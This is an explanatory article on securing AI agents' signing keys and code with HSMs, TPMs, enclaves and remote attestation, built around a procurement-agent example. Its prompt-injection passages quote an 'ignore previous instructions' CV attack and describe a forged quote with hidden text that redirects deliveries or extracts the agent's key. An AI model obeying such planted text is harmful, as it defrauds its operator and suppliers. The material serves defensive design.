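# Hardware Requirements for High-Tier AI Agents: Secure Hardware for Keys and Code

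## AI agents, their credentials and private keys

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and online services with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to publish code, answer customers and process invoices. Services need a way to check whether to accept an agent's request, so the agent presents a credential. This may be a password-like token or a digital signature made with a secret number called a private key. Anyone else who obtains the token or key can act as the agent.

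Several groups propose that the most powerful or most trusted agents keep their private keys in secure hardware, either a dedicated key-holding device or a protected area inside a processor. Some also propose that these agents prove what code they run. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends hardware-backed keys for "high-risk, high-capability agents" in its guide *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

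### The parties around an agent

The model reads and produces text. To use a tool, it outputs structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The agent runtime is ordinary software, separate from the model, that launches the model, passes it tools and carries out its requests. The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the agent and controls the machines or cloud account it runs on. The relying party is the service that receives the agent's request and must decide whether to trust it.

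An AI agent's model never needs to handle a key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that treats the model and every process it starts as untrusted. In this design, the runtime owns the network connections, and a separate program holds the keys and signs with them.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an agent looks like any other client application to the relying party. Identifying an agent takes two checks, one on the software and one on the person it acts for, including what that person delegated. People often confuse the two by giving an agent their own login. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that nobody can then establish whether the person or the agent acted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of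 agentic AI services* (2026) treats accountability as a separate class of risk.

### Bearer secrets and digital signatures

Most agents authenticate with bearer secrets such as API keys and access tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token travels with each request, so it can leak at many points. NIST notes that such tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. OAuth's own tokens are bearer tokens by default.

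With a digital signature, the signer sends the result of a calculation, not the secret used to make it. The signer has a key pair, made up of a private key for making signatures and a public key that anyone may have and use to check them. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three families of algorithm, including ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves and serves well as an illustration.

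Everyone using the scheme shares a fixed curve and a starting point $G$ on it, whose multiples repeat after $n$ steps. The private key is a random whole number $d$ smaller than $n$, and the public key is the point $Q = dG$, which is $G$ added to itself $d$ times. A computer can calculate $Q$ from $d$ quickly, but recovering $d$ from $Q$ is infeasible on any ordinary computer. NIST does not expect these algorithms to withstand a large quantum computer.

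To sign a message, the signer first puts it through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short number $h$. Nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same hash. The signer then picks a fresh secret number $k$, takes $r$ from the horizontal coordinate of the point $kG$, and computes

$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$

The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. The verifier uses the message, the signature and $Q$ to compute $s^{-1}hG + s^{-1}rQ$. Since $Q = dG$, this equals $s^{-1}(h + rd)G$, which is $kG$, and its horizontal coordinate gives back $r$. If someone alters a single digit of the message, $h$ changes and the check fails.

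The formula for $s$ also explains why it matters where a key is kept. Because $d$ is one of the formula's inputs, whatever computes the signature, whether a laptop, a cloud server or a chip, must have access to $d$ while doing so. Anyone with a copy of $d$ can use another machine to produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the owner's.

Interception is a smaller problem for signed requests than for bearer tokens. A thief can use a captured token to make new requests, but can at worst resend a captured signed message. To guard against resending, signed requests usually carry a serial number or a one-time challenge from the relying party.

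A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer is. In NIST's example, a stranger could make a key pair at home, sign a letter with it and pass the letter off as the US President's. To address this, a certification authority that the relying party already trusts checks the key owner's identity and signs a certificate linking the owner's name to a public key. The relying party verifies the authority's signature with the same mathematics it uses to verify the owner's.

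*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adapting the certificate format that websites already use for AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, one author's proposal to the body that writes internet standards, which has not endorsed it. The proposal adds fields for the agent's owner, its permitted actions, a trust level from 0 to 4 and the address of a kill switch. The draft's illustrative certificate is for a "procurement-bot" at Samsung Electronics and is valid for one year.

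### A procurement agent signs an order

Suppose a pump manufacturer runs a procurement agent of this kind. The agent reads stock lists and suppliers' quotes, and it may sign purchase orders of up to 5,000 euros on its own. Larger orders go to a manager. When the plant runs low on bearings, an order goes out as follows.

1. The model reads the stock list and a quote, then emits a request to sign a purchase order for 400 bearings at 4,800 euros, for delivery to the plant.
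2. The runtime checks the request against the manufacturer's limits, fills in the order form and computes its hash.
3. The runtime obtains a signature on the hash, using the agent's private key.
4. The runtime sends the supplier the order, the signature and the agent's certificate.
5. The supplier, as relying party, recomputes the hash from the order it received and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

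Under Sharif's draft, the supplier must also check the certificate itself. It must trace the certificate to an authority it trusts and confirm that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. It must then confirm that the agent's trust level is high enough for the action (Level 3 for approving a purchase order) and that the listed permissions cover it. If another agent delegated the task, the supplier must also verify that delegation only narrowed the authority. If any check fails, the supplier must reject the order.

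An agent is "high-tier" if it ranks at or near the top of a grading scheme and so faces stricter requirements. The schemes grade different things. Sharif ranks the agent's authority, the Coalition for Secure AI combines the agent's capability with the sensitivity of what it can reach, and Ganesan ranks the protection around the key.

The supplier's checks can all succeed without the supplier learning where the private key was during step 3. Sharif writes that agents' keys must be stored securely, "preferably" in hardware, but none of the agent-specific fields in the certificate records whether the operator did so. The manufacturer has at least five options.

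| Where the key sits | What happens at step 3 | Who could copy the key |
|---|---|---|
| File on disk | The runtime reads the file and signs in its own memory | Any program with the same user's permissions, including tools that the model calls |
| Environment variable (a setting the runtime receives at launch) | The runtime signs in its own memory | The runtime and, usually, any process it starts |
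| Software vault | The vault checks the caller, then releases the key into the caller's memory | Anyone who can read that memory |
| Separate device | The runtime sends the hash and the device returns a signature | Nobody, short of an attack on the device, if the device made the key and never exports it |
| Protected enclave | Code inside a shielded part of the processor signs | The code inside, or someone who defeats the processor's shielding |

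Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, object to all the software arrangements on the same ground: at some moment the raw key is in memory that other software can read. A vault is better than a file, since it keeps the key off the disk and can refuse a caller, but a dump of the caller's memory at the right moment still recovers the key. (Some vaults sign on the caller's behalf instead of releasing the key. The exposure then moves to the vault's own server.)

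The separate device could be a Hardware Security Module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine for holding keys, or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in a computer. The runtime never receives $d$, only a reference number that is valid only during its current session with the device. Sambrook and Sovio add that the guarantee is strongest for a key generated on the device, because an imported key has already existed elsewhere. The protected enclave, or Trusted Execution Environment (TEE), protects running code as well as the key.

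### Prompt injection

So far, the order has been one the manufacturer wanted. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply.

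It may comply because a language model processes the operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, without separating instructions from data. The post's title compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into web forms. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection by making the database treat form entries only as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

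An attacker could email the procurement agent a forged quote in the supplier's name, with a new delivery address in white text. At step 1 the model copies that address into its request. The amount is still 4,800 euros, so the runtime's limit doesn't catch the change. The request has a genuine signature, a valid certificate and a sufficient trust level, so the supplier ships the bearings to the attacker's warehouse. A fixed rule in the runtime restricting delivery addresses would stop the order. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

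What the attacker can do next depends on where the key is stored. If it is in a file, the attacker can use the hidden text to tell the agent to open the file and send back the contents. Tools that the agent calls commonly have the same read permissions as the agent, so this may well work. The attacker can then sign orders for any amount on another machine, outside the runtime's limits, until the manufacturer notices and revokes the certificate. If the key is in a separate device, the request for the key fails, and the attacker has to keep working through the agent, one order at a time and within whatever limits the runtime enforces. Sambrook and Sovio describe this as moving the attack from reading the key to persuading the agent to use it.

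### What a hardware rule might settle

A rule that says "high-tier agents must use secure hardware" could be an answer to any of three questions:

- Can anyone copy the key?
- Who can cause the key to sign?
- What code is asking for the signature?

Key-holding devices protect against copying better than they protect against other threats. Without a copy of the key, anyone placing bad orders has to go through the manufacturer's own systems, whereas someone with a copy could place orders that the manufacturer never sees.

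Controlling signing is harder, because a device that signs for the runtime may also sign for something else on the same machine. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. To compensate, the proposed design checks in software which program started the requesting process, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. Malicious software on the procurement server might therefore get its own orders signed by submitting their hashes, without seeing the key.

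Remote attestation lets a distant party check what code a protected environment has loaded. The hardware signs a statement containing a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration. The supplier could use it to refuse orders from a runtime whose spending limits someone had removed. The Coalition for Secure AI also worries about an attacker who replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials, and a measurement that covered the model's files would reveal the swap. But the forged quote changes none of these files, so the measurement still matches when the approved model, loaded by the approved runtime, reads the white text.

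## How a Hardware Security Module protects a key

An HSM is a small computer built solely to hold keys and calculate with them. Some are expansion cards inside a server, and others are rack-mounted boxes that many servers share over a network. Each has its own processor, memory and random number generator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

### The life of a key inside the device

The HSM generates the procurement agent's private key, a random number $d$, from readings of a physical source of electrical noise. It then computes the public key $Q = dG$ and releases only $Q$, so no person or program at the manufacturer ever sees $d$. When the manufacturer asks a certification authority for a certificate on $Q$, the HSM signs the request to prove that it holds the matching private key.

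The device needs fresh randomness again for every ECDSA signature, because the formula for $s$ includes a second secret, $k$. Anyone who learns the $k$ behind a single signature can rearrange the formula to recover the private key:

$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$

Using the same $k$ for two signatures is just as bad. Both signatures then have the same $r$, and an observer can compute $k = (h_1 - h_2)(s_1 - s_2)^{-1} \bmod n$ from public values alone. Keeping $d$ inside the device would not protect it if the runtime could choose $k$, so HSMs generate $k$ internally and erase it after use.

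When creating the key, the administrator also sets what the device may later do with it. Cryptsoft's *Private Key Objects* lists these settings in PKCS #11, the standard programming interface for these devices. A key marked "sensitive" never leaves the device in readable form. A key marked "extractable" may leave in encrypted form. The administrator can tighten these settings later but not loosen them, so nobody can make a non-extractable key extractable. The device also records whether the key has always been sensitive and whether it has never been extractable. For a key imported from a file, it records "no" on both counts, even if the key's current settings are strict.

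Some HSMs can sign a statement about a key for outsiders to check. *Public Preview* (chenkaren, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, announced this feature for Azure Managed HSM, a Microsoft cloud service. A customer downloads the signed statement and verifies that the key is inside the hardware, without having to trust the cloud provider. An operator could pass the statement on to a supplier. It would show how the operator stores the key, which no field in Sharif's proposed certificate records, but it would not show who can use the key.

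Before it signs anything, the HSM authenticates the caller, usually with a PIN or password. According to Microsoft, the Thales Luna 7 devices behind Azure Dedicated HSM, a service it is retiring, use passwords. Network devices commonly also require a certificate from the connecting machine. An unattended agent has no human to type the password, so its runtime has to read it from a file or a vault, and the operator again has to store a bearer secret. This secret is less dangerous than a bare private key because it is useless to anyone who cannot reach the device, and the administrator can change it without replacing the key. But a thief who is already on the manufacturer's network could use it to log in and sign.

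A key stored in only one device is lost if that device fails. The usual remedy is key wrapping, in which the HSM encrypts the key with another key, called the wrapping key, and exports the result. A second HSM that holds the same wrapping key can then decrypt the exported key internally. Companies also use wrapping to move keys from HSMs on their own premises to a cloud provider's HSMs.

Wrapping lets a key leave the device in encrypted form, and a careless configuration can let attackers exploit this. If the administrator also allows the wrapping key to decrypt ordinary data, an attacker with access to the interface can ask the device to wrap the signing key and then decrypt the result as ordinary data. The device returns the signing key in readable form, although each request was legitimate on its own. Administrators can prevent this by giving wrapping keys no other use, or by marking the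 signing key non-extractable, which prevents anyone from wrapping it through the standard interface. For non-extractable keys, vendors offer their own methods of copying between devices that share a master secret.

An agent's signing key often needs no backup. If the key is lost, the manufacturer can generate a new one and obtain a new certificate, and anyone with the old public key can still verify earlier signatures. Losing an encryption key, by contrast, means losing the data it encrypted.

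Finally, an attacker with physical access may try to drill into the device, or vary its voltage or temperature to cause errors that reveal information about its keys. HSM designers surround the circuits with sensors, and often with a fine conductive mesh whose circuit breaks if someone cuts it. If the device detects an intrusion, it erases its keys. The extent of these protections depends on the model's certification level. Erasing a key keeps it from the attacker, but the manufacturer can no longer use it either, so anyone with physical access can still stop the agent from signing.

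### One purchase order through PKCS #11

PKCS #11 was developed around smart cards, which also sign without revealing the key. According to OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40*, as such applications spread, they needed one interface to every maker's device. The standard defines functions that an application calls through a library from the device's maker, and the library translates the calls into the device's own commands. OASIS approved version 3.1 in July 2023. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) adds signature algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

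The order for 400 bearings would pass through the interface like this:

1. The runtime calls `C_OpenSession` to open a session with the device and `C_Login` to present the password.
2. It calls `C_FindObjects` to look for a private key labelled "procurement-agent". The device returns a handle, for example the number 17.
3. The runtime fills in the order and computes its SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long.
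4. It calls `C_SignInit` with handle 17 and the name of the algorithm, ECDSA. The device checks that the caller has logged in and that the key's settings allow signing.
5. It calls `C_Sign` with the 32 bytes. The device picks $k$, computes $r$ and $s$, and returns them as 64 bytes.
6. The runtime attaches the signature to the order and sends both to the supplier with the agent's certificate.

A runtime would normally log in and find the key once at startup, then repeat only the later steps for each order. If hidden text in a quote tricks the agent into revealing everything it can find about its key, the attacker gets only this session's handle, the number 17.

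Under PKCS #11, a login applies to the whole application, so once one session has logged in, every other session that the same program has open with the device is logged in too. A malicious plug-in running inside the runtime's process could therefore call `C_Sign` with handle 17 without the password. An optional setting requires the password before every signature, which is a real safeguard when a person types it but adds almost no protection when the runtime has it stored.

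Because the interface is standard, operators can change devices easily. Sambrook and Sovio developed their signing system against SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM in software, and then moved it to an Infineon TPM by changing one line of configuration. This flexibility makes auditing harder, because an agent whose code makes all the right PKCS #11 calls may be using only software, and the signatures would look the same. An auditor would need to inspect the installation or obtain a signed statement from the device.

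### TPMs, smart cards, cloud services and split keys

HSMs are not the only way to keep a key out of the runtime's memory.

A **Trusted Platform Module (TPM)** belongs to one computer and is either a separate chip on the main board or a protected function of the processor. It has little storage, so it typically leaves keys on the computer's disk, encrypted so that only that TPM can decrypt them, and loads them when needed. An attacker who copies the disk cannot use the keys, but malicious software running on that computer with the right permissions can use the TPM to sign data with them.

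A **smart card** or **secure element** puts similar functions in a chip that a person carries, or that a manufacturer builds into a phone or a USB security key. Some USB security keys sign only after someone touches them, so they are a poor fit for an agent that works through the night. They would suit the manager who approves orders above 5,000 euros.

A **cloud key-management service** signs data online, using HSMs that the provider runs. Microsoft offers several levels of isolation between customers. Azure Key Vault Premium uses a pool of HSMs that customers share, Managed HSM gives each customer its own isolated partitions, and Cloud HSM also gives the customer administrative control. The runtime authenticates to the service with its cloud identity, often by presenting an access token. Someone who steals the token can't extract the key, but may be able to request signatures until the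 token expires, from anywhere the customer's network rules allow.

**Multi-party signing** avoids having a whole key anywhere. Two servers might each generate a random number, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and publish $Q = d_1G + d_2G$. The private key is $d_1 + d_2$, but neither server ever learns the sum. The arithmetic is easiest to see in EdDSA, another of the signature families that NIST approves, where a signature contains

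$s = k + ed \bmod n$

and $e$ is a hash that covers the message. Each server computes $s_i = k_i + ed_i$ from its own secrets, and adding the two results gives a valid signature. (Real schemes add steps to stop a dishonest server from choosing its numbers to cheat the other. ECDSA takes more work, because its formula multiplies secrets together.) Some schemes split the key among more servers and let any sufficiently large group sign.

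Multi-party signing needs no special hardware, and it can restrict the use of a key in ways a lone HSM doesn't. If a separate company runs the second server, that company can apply its own spending limits and refuse to sign. A rule requiring a hardware device would exclude this option, even though an attacker would have to break into two organisations to copy the key.

| Arrangement | Who can extract the key | Who can invoke it | Typical cost | Speed |
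|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Nobody through the interface, if the key is non-extractable and the device sound | Software with the password and a connection | From hundreds of dollars for a small USB model to tens of thousands for an appliance | Over a million operations a second on one high-end card |
| TPM | Nobody, short of an attack on the chip | Permitted software on the same computer | A few dollars, and most business computers have one | Around ten signatures a second |
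| Smart card or secure element | Nobody, short of an attack on the chip | Whoever has the card and PIN, sometimes with a touch | Tens of dollars | A few signatures a second |
| Cloud key service | Nobody, if the provider's HSMs and export rules hold | Any holder of a cloud credential with signing rights | A monthly charge per key or per device, often with a small fee per signature | Hundreds or thousands a second, within the provider's quota |
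| Multi-party signing | Only someone who collects enough shares | Enough participants acting together | Several separately run servers | Limited by messages between the servers |

Prices differ greatly between models, and many appliance makers quote only on request, so estimates finer than an order of magnitude would be misleading. Speed figures can also mislead. Microsoft says a single Marvell LiquidSecurity2 card can perform over one million cryptographic operations a second and hold 100,000 key pairs, but it doesn't say which operations. Symmetric encryption takes far less computation than a public-key signature, so the card may sign much more slowly than that figure. For its payment HSM, which uses a different device and handles banking commands, Microsoft quotes 60 to 2,500 calls a second.

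High throughput matters little for a single agent. Ten signatures a second is 864,000 a day, which is more than the number of orders a pump manufacturer places. High throughput matters for a cloud platform that signs on behalf of thousands of agents, or for a web server that uses its key for every new connection.

### Microsoft's Integrated HSM

A shared HSM on a network struggles with busy servers of this kind. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, describes the usual arrangement as a central cluster that servers reach through encrypted connections, and lists scaling among its problems. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, a server can either send every operation to the cluster and wait for the reply, or the cluster can release the key into the server's memory, where other software might read it. A single failure or break-in at a central service can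 also affect many workloads, which Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* calls a shared "blast radius".

Microsoft's solution is to put a security chip of its own design in every new Azure server. The chip holds a working copy of the key and has circuits for encrypting, decrypting and signing. Central services still manage the key over its lifetime and set its policies. The chip has hardware-isolated partitions for different workloads, and each workload can request operations on its keys but can't read them. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Hardware Security to Help Thwart the World’s 3rd Largest GDP* notes that the server no longer has to set up a secure connection to a central machine. However, Microsoft had to make the chip small and power-efficient enough for a single server.

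The chip is a cache, and keys in it disappear when the virtual machine restarts. The runtime must then load the key again, so an attacker who can impersonate the runtime to the central service is still a threat. *Microsoft Azure Introduces Azure Integrated HSM* (simranparkhe, 2025) announced a public preview in September 2025. By May 2026, the feature was generally available at no extra charge, according to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview*. It worked only on Windows virtual machines with at least eight virtual cores, and customers had to switch it on. It did not yet work on confidential virtual machines, which run inside a Trusted Execution Environment.

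Microsoft began opening the design in April 2026, when it published the firmware with an independent audit report and said that the driver and the rest of the software would follow. In mid-October, Russinovich and Dighe (2026) presented the open-source technology in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* on Microsoft's Azure blog. Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* reports that the three companies set up a group the same week to write an open specification for HSMs built into servers. The group belongs to the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs.

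The companies argue in their announcement that current practice requires keys to cross the network or sit in unprotected memory. That is a fair criticism of systems that release keys, but a network HSM that signs on request receives a hash and returns a signature, while the key stays inside the HSM. Delay and scaling are better arguments for the chip.

Publishing the firmware lets outsiders examine how it separates one customer's keys from another's. To confirm that a particular chip runs that code, a customer would still have to compare the chip's signed report of its firmware with the published version. The repository describes the chip as "designed to meet" the US government's FIPS 140-3 Level 3 standard, which is a weaker claim than citing a certificate.

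The extra speed would make little difference to an agent that signs a few orders an hour. Price could matter more. If the chip comes with the server, the operator spends much less to follow a rule requiring keys to be kept in hardware, at least on machines that support the chip.

### What the device cannot check

An HSM would not stop the order based on the forged quote, because the request comes from the genuine runtime with the correct password. The device receives only a 32-byte hash and cannot work out the delivery address from it. Microsoft's cloud service likewise defines its ECDSA signing options over hashes rather than documents. PKCS #11 also allows an application to send the whole document for the device to hash, but a general-purpose HSM would still process the order as a string of bytes, without interpreting the address or price.

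Some HSMs can partly check the contents of a request. Payment HSMs can do so because they process banking messages in fixed formats. Some general-purpose HSMs let a customer install small programs inside the device. The manufacturer could use such a program to read each order and reject any above 5,000 euros or bound for an unlisted address, and an attacker who took over the runtime could not remove these limits. This works only for rules that the manufacturer can state exactly in advance, so it would not stop an order for bearings that the plant doesn't need if the price and address were permitted.

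With an ordinary HSM, the program that computes the hash determines what the key signs, and that program runs outside the device. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (November 2026) reports that signing services commonly share a host with logging software and web routers that never need the key, and finds the same pattern in AI agent systems. If any of these other programs can reach the signing session, an attacker who compromises it can submit hashes from there.

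## How a Trusted Execution Environment protects and attests running code

A Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) protects the program that prepares a request as well as the key that signs it. If the procurement agent's runtime fills in orders, checks its limits and computes hashes inside a TEE, other software on the server can't read its memory or alter an order before the runtime signs it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use TEEs for biometric checks and keys, and that cloud providers sell them as "confidential computing". A TEE can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it loaded.

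### Isolation and memory encryption

On an ordinary server, the operating system controls the memory of every program. A cloud server adds a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and controls the memory of all of them. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor, or a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider, can copy a private key out of any customer's virtual machine.

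A TEE removes this access with encryption and access checks. The processor encrypts protected data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that it never gives to the hypervisor. A hypervisor that can't read a block of memory could still overwrite it with an older copy, so the processor also controls which software can write to each block. AMD's version keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block and rejects writes from any other source.

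The hypervisor still decides when the protected program runs, so it can stop the program. Files and network messages pass through outside software, so the program must encrypt them itself. An observer may also learn something from side channels, such as the program's timing or pattern of memory use. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to do more.

### How much goes inside the boundary

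The trusted boundary contains everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, compares six hardware platforms and finds that none suits every deployment. The platforms differ most in how much software they put inside the boundary.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) draws the tightest boundary, protecting only part of one program, called an enclave, and leaving the operating system outside. The procurement agent's enclave could contain just the private key, the spending limits and the signing code, which is little enough for an auditor to read in full. But protected memory is limited and every switch into or out of the enclave takes time, so SGX works better for the sensitive parts of an agent than for a whole agent.

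Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The manufacturer could move its existing agent into one with few changes, but it would have to trust the operating system and every library and tool it installs there, since a flaw in any of them might expose the key. Any logging software it installs in the same virtual machine is also inside the protected boundary. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) offers similar protected machines called realms, though most of the agent uses that Forough and colleagues found for it are research prototypes.

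AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Nitro Enclaves, which are stripped-down virtual machines split off from a customer's larger one, with no permanent storage and no way for an administrator to log in. The AWS hypervisor enforces the separation and, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, signs the statements about what each enclave loaded. A customer therefore has to trust the cloud provider's hypervisor, which TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to exclude. That may be acceptable to a manufacturer mainly worried about malware on its own server. AWS has a related feature for ordinary virtual machines. *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that two of that feature's measurements stand for boot code that AWS controls. Those two values stay constant so that AWS can update the code, so a customer can't use them to detect changes to it.

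None of these CPU technologies by itself protects a model running on a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia's confidential computing mode, available on its H100 and later data-centre GPUs, blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory. It also encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU and, on multi-GPU Blackwell systems, between GPUs. The GPU still depends on the software that sends it code and data, so it needs a CPU-side TEE such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The trusted boundary then includes two chip makers' hardware and firmware and all the code in the virtual machine.

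### Remote attestation step by step

The supplier can't see any of this remotely. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force has approved, sets out a common vocabulary for checking it. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects, and a relying party acts on the result. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses to transact with a system whose state it can't confirm. The supplier could apply the same rule to orders.

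Details differ between platforms, but a typical exchange has six steps:

1. **Measured launch.** The hardware hashes the first piece of code before running it. That code hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the agent's runtime.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Signed report.** The protected program creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, its firmware version, the verifier's random number and a hash of the temporary public key.
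4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier traces the signature through a series of certificates to one belonging to the hardware's manufacturer.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values and checks the random number and the firmware version.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the verifier encrypts a secret, such as a signing key, with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected program can decrypt it.

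In the first step, many systems combine the hashes in a register $R$ that software can add to but not set directly:

$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel H(\text{component}))$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $\parallel$ joins two values end to end. A malicious component can add more hashes after it loads, but it can't remove its own hash. The final value also depends on the order in which the components loaded.

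Each of the later steps blocks a specific attack. Without the random number, an attacker could resend a report made before the machine was compromised. Without the temporary key, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a healthy machine and receive the secret on another one. Without the certificate chain, anyone could write a report and sign it with their own key.

Choosing the reference value is the hard part for an outsider. The pump manufacturer knows which hash to expect because it built the software, but the supplier would see only a string of digits that identifies the code without describing it. To learn what the code does, the supplier would need the source code and a build process that reproduces the same hash, or an auditor it trusts to have checked both.

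### One changed line in the procurement agent

The manufacturer could use Nitro Enclaves with AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which keeps its master keys in HSMs. Developers build the runtime, the 5,000-euro limit and a list of permitted delivery addresses into an enclave image. The build tool prints a 384-bit hash of the image, which AWS calls PCR0 and which in this example begins with `4c1e`. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes how an administrator can write a policy that allows KMS to decrypt data only for an enclave with that hash.

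On its first run, the enclave asks KMS to generate the agent's signing key pair. The manufacturer stores the private key on disk in a form that only KMS can decrypt. Each time the agent restarts, it has to get the key back:

1. The hypervisor loads the image and records its hash.
2. The runtime creates a temporary key pair and asks the hypervisor for a signed document containing the hash and the temporary public key.
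3. The runtime sends KMS this document and the encrypted signing key.
4. KMS checks the hypervisor's signature and compares the hash with the policy.
5. KMS decrypts the signing key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and returns it.
6. The runtime decrypts the signing key inside the enclave and begins signing orders.

AWS KMS doesn't send a challenge in this exchange, so a thief could resend an old attestation document. But KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in that document, so only the original enclave can read it.

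Now an attacker with administrator rights on the server changes one line of the runtime, raising `MAX_ORDER_EUR` from 5000 to 50000, and rebuilds the image.

| Stage | Approved image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Starts normally | Starts normally |
| Hash recorded by the hypervisor | `4c1e…` | `b07d…` |
| Signature on the document | Valid | Valid |
| Comparison with the key policy | Match | No match |
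| Reply from KMS | Signing key, encrypted for the enclave | Access denied |

The hardware lets the edited runtime run, and the hypervisor's attestation document accurately reports its hash. The attack fails when that hash is compared with the expected one, because adding a single zero to the code produces a completely different hash. The edited runtime can fill in an order for 50,000 euros, but it can't sign the order because it has no key.

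This outcome depends on how the administrator wrote the policy. A policy tied to PCR0 needs an update after every legitimate change to the software. For flexibility, AWS recommends combining the measurements of the server's assigned role (PCR3) and the certificate that signed the image (PCR8). Under that policy, the edited image would receive the key if the attacker could get it signed with the company's usual certificate, so security also depends on the company's code-signing process. If the administrator doesn't write a policy, KMS applies a default that doesn't require attestation. Anyone with permission to edit the policy can also add `b07d…` to it. The arrangement protects the manufacturer from an intruder on its server, but it gives the supplier no assurance about the manufacturer itself.

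### Choosing what to measure

In this example, the limits are part of the image. If the runtime read them from a settings file after launch, the attacker could change the file and the hash would still match. Operators therefore have to decide which parts of an agent to measure.

| Part of the agent | When it changes | What a matching hash shows |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime and signing code | At each software release | The approved program is making the requests |
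| Policy, such as limits and addresses | When the business changes its rules | The approved rules are in force |
| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | When the operator changes models | The approved model is loaded |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Often, as staff adjust the wording | The standing instructions are the approved ones |
| Memory, quotes and other incoming text | During every task | Nothing in advance, because nobody knows what to expect |

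*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model from that of an agent. Two deployments with the same weights are the same model, but they are different agents if they have different prompts and tools. A running container or process has a third identity, and its credentials identify it but don't guarantee what it will do next. An attestation of the runtime alone doesn't guarantee this either.

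*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) focuses on the agent's configuration. Before each run, its software compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with stored values, and refuses to start the agent if any of them differ. This would catch changes to a prompt that the manufacturer keeps outside its enclave image. But the design is so far a simulation, and it doesn't measure the program's binary files, its container or the host. The checks run in the same process as the agent and produce no hardware-signed report, so an attacker who controls that process could change the result.

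The most complete measurement comes from Omega, a TEE-based agent platform built on AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). Omega measures the platform first, then the agent's code, model and policy. For each request, it adds hashes of the user's input, the user's own policy and the result. It reuses earlier measurements and hashes only what is new. Its developers used an automated prover to confirm that, if the hardware's own reports are sound, a valid final report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The prototype they tested lacked the design's measured boot process and some of its internal isolation.

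Hashing the input creates a record that an investigator could use after a fraudulent order to establish which quote the agent had read before producing it. Hashing does little to prevent the order, because attestation compares a hash with an expected value, and a new quote has no expected value, whether it is genuine or forged. A verifier could require a fixed system prompt but not fixed quotes, because an agent that read only text approved in advance could do little useful work.

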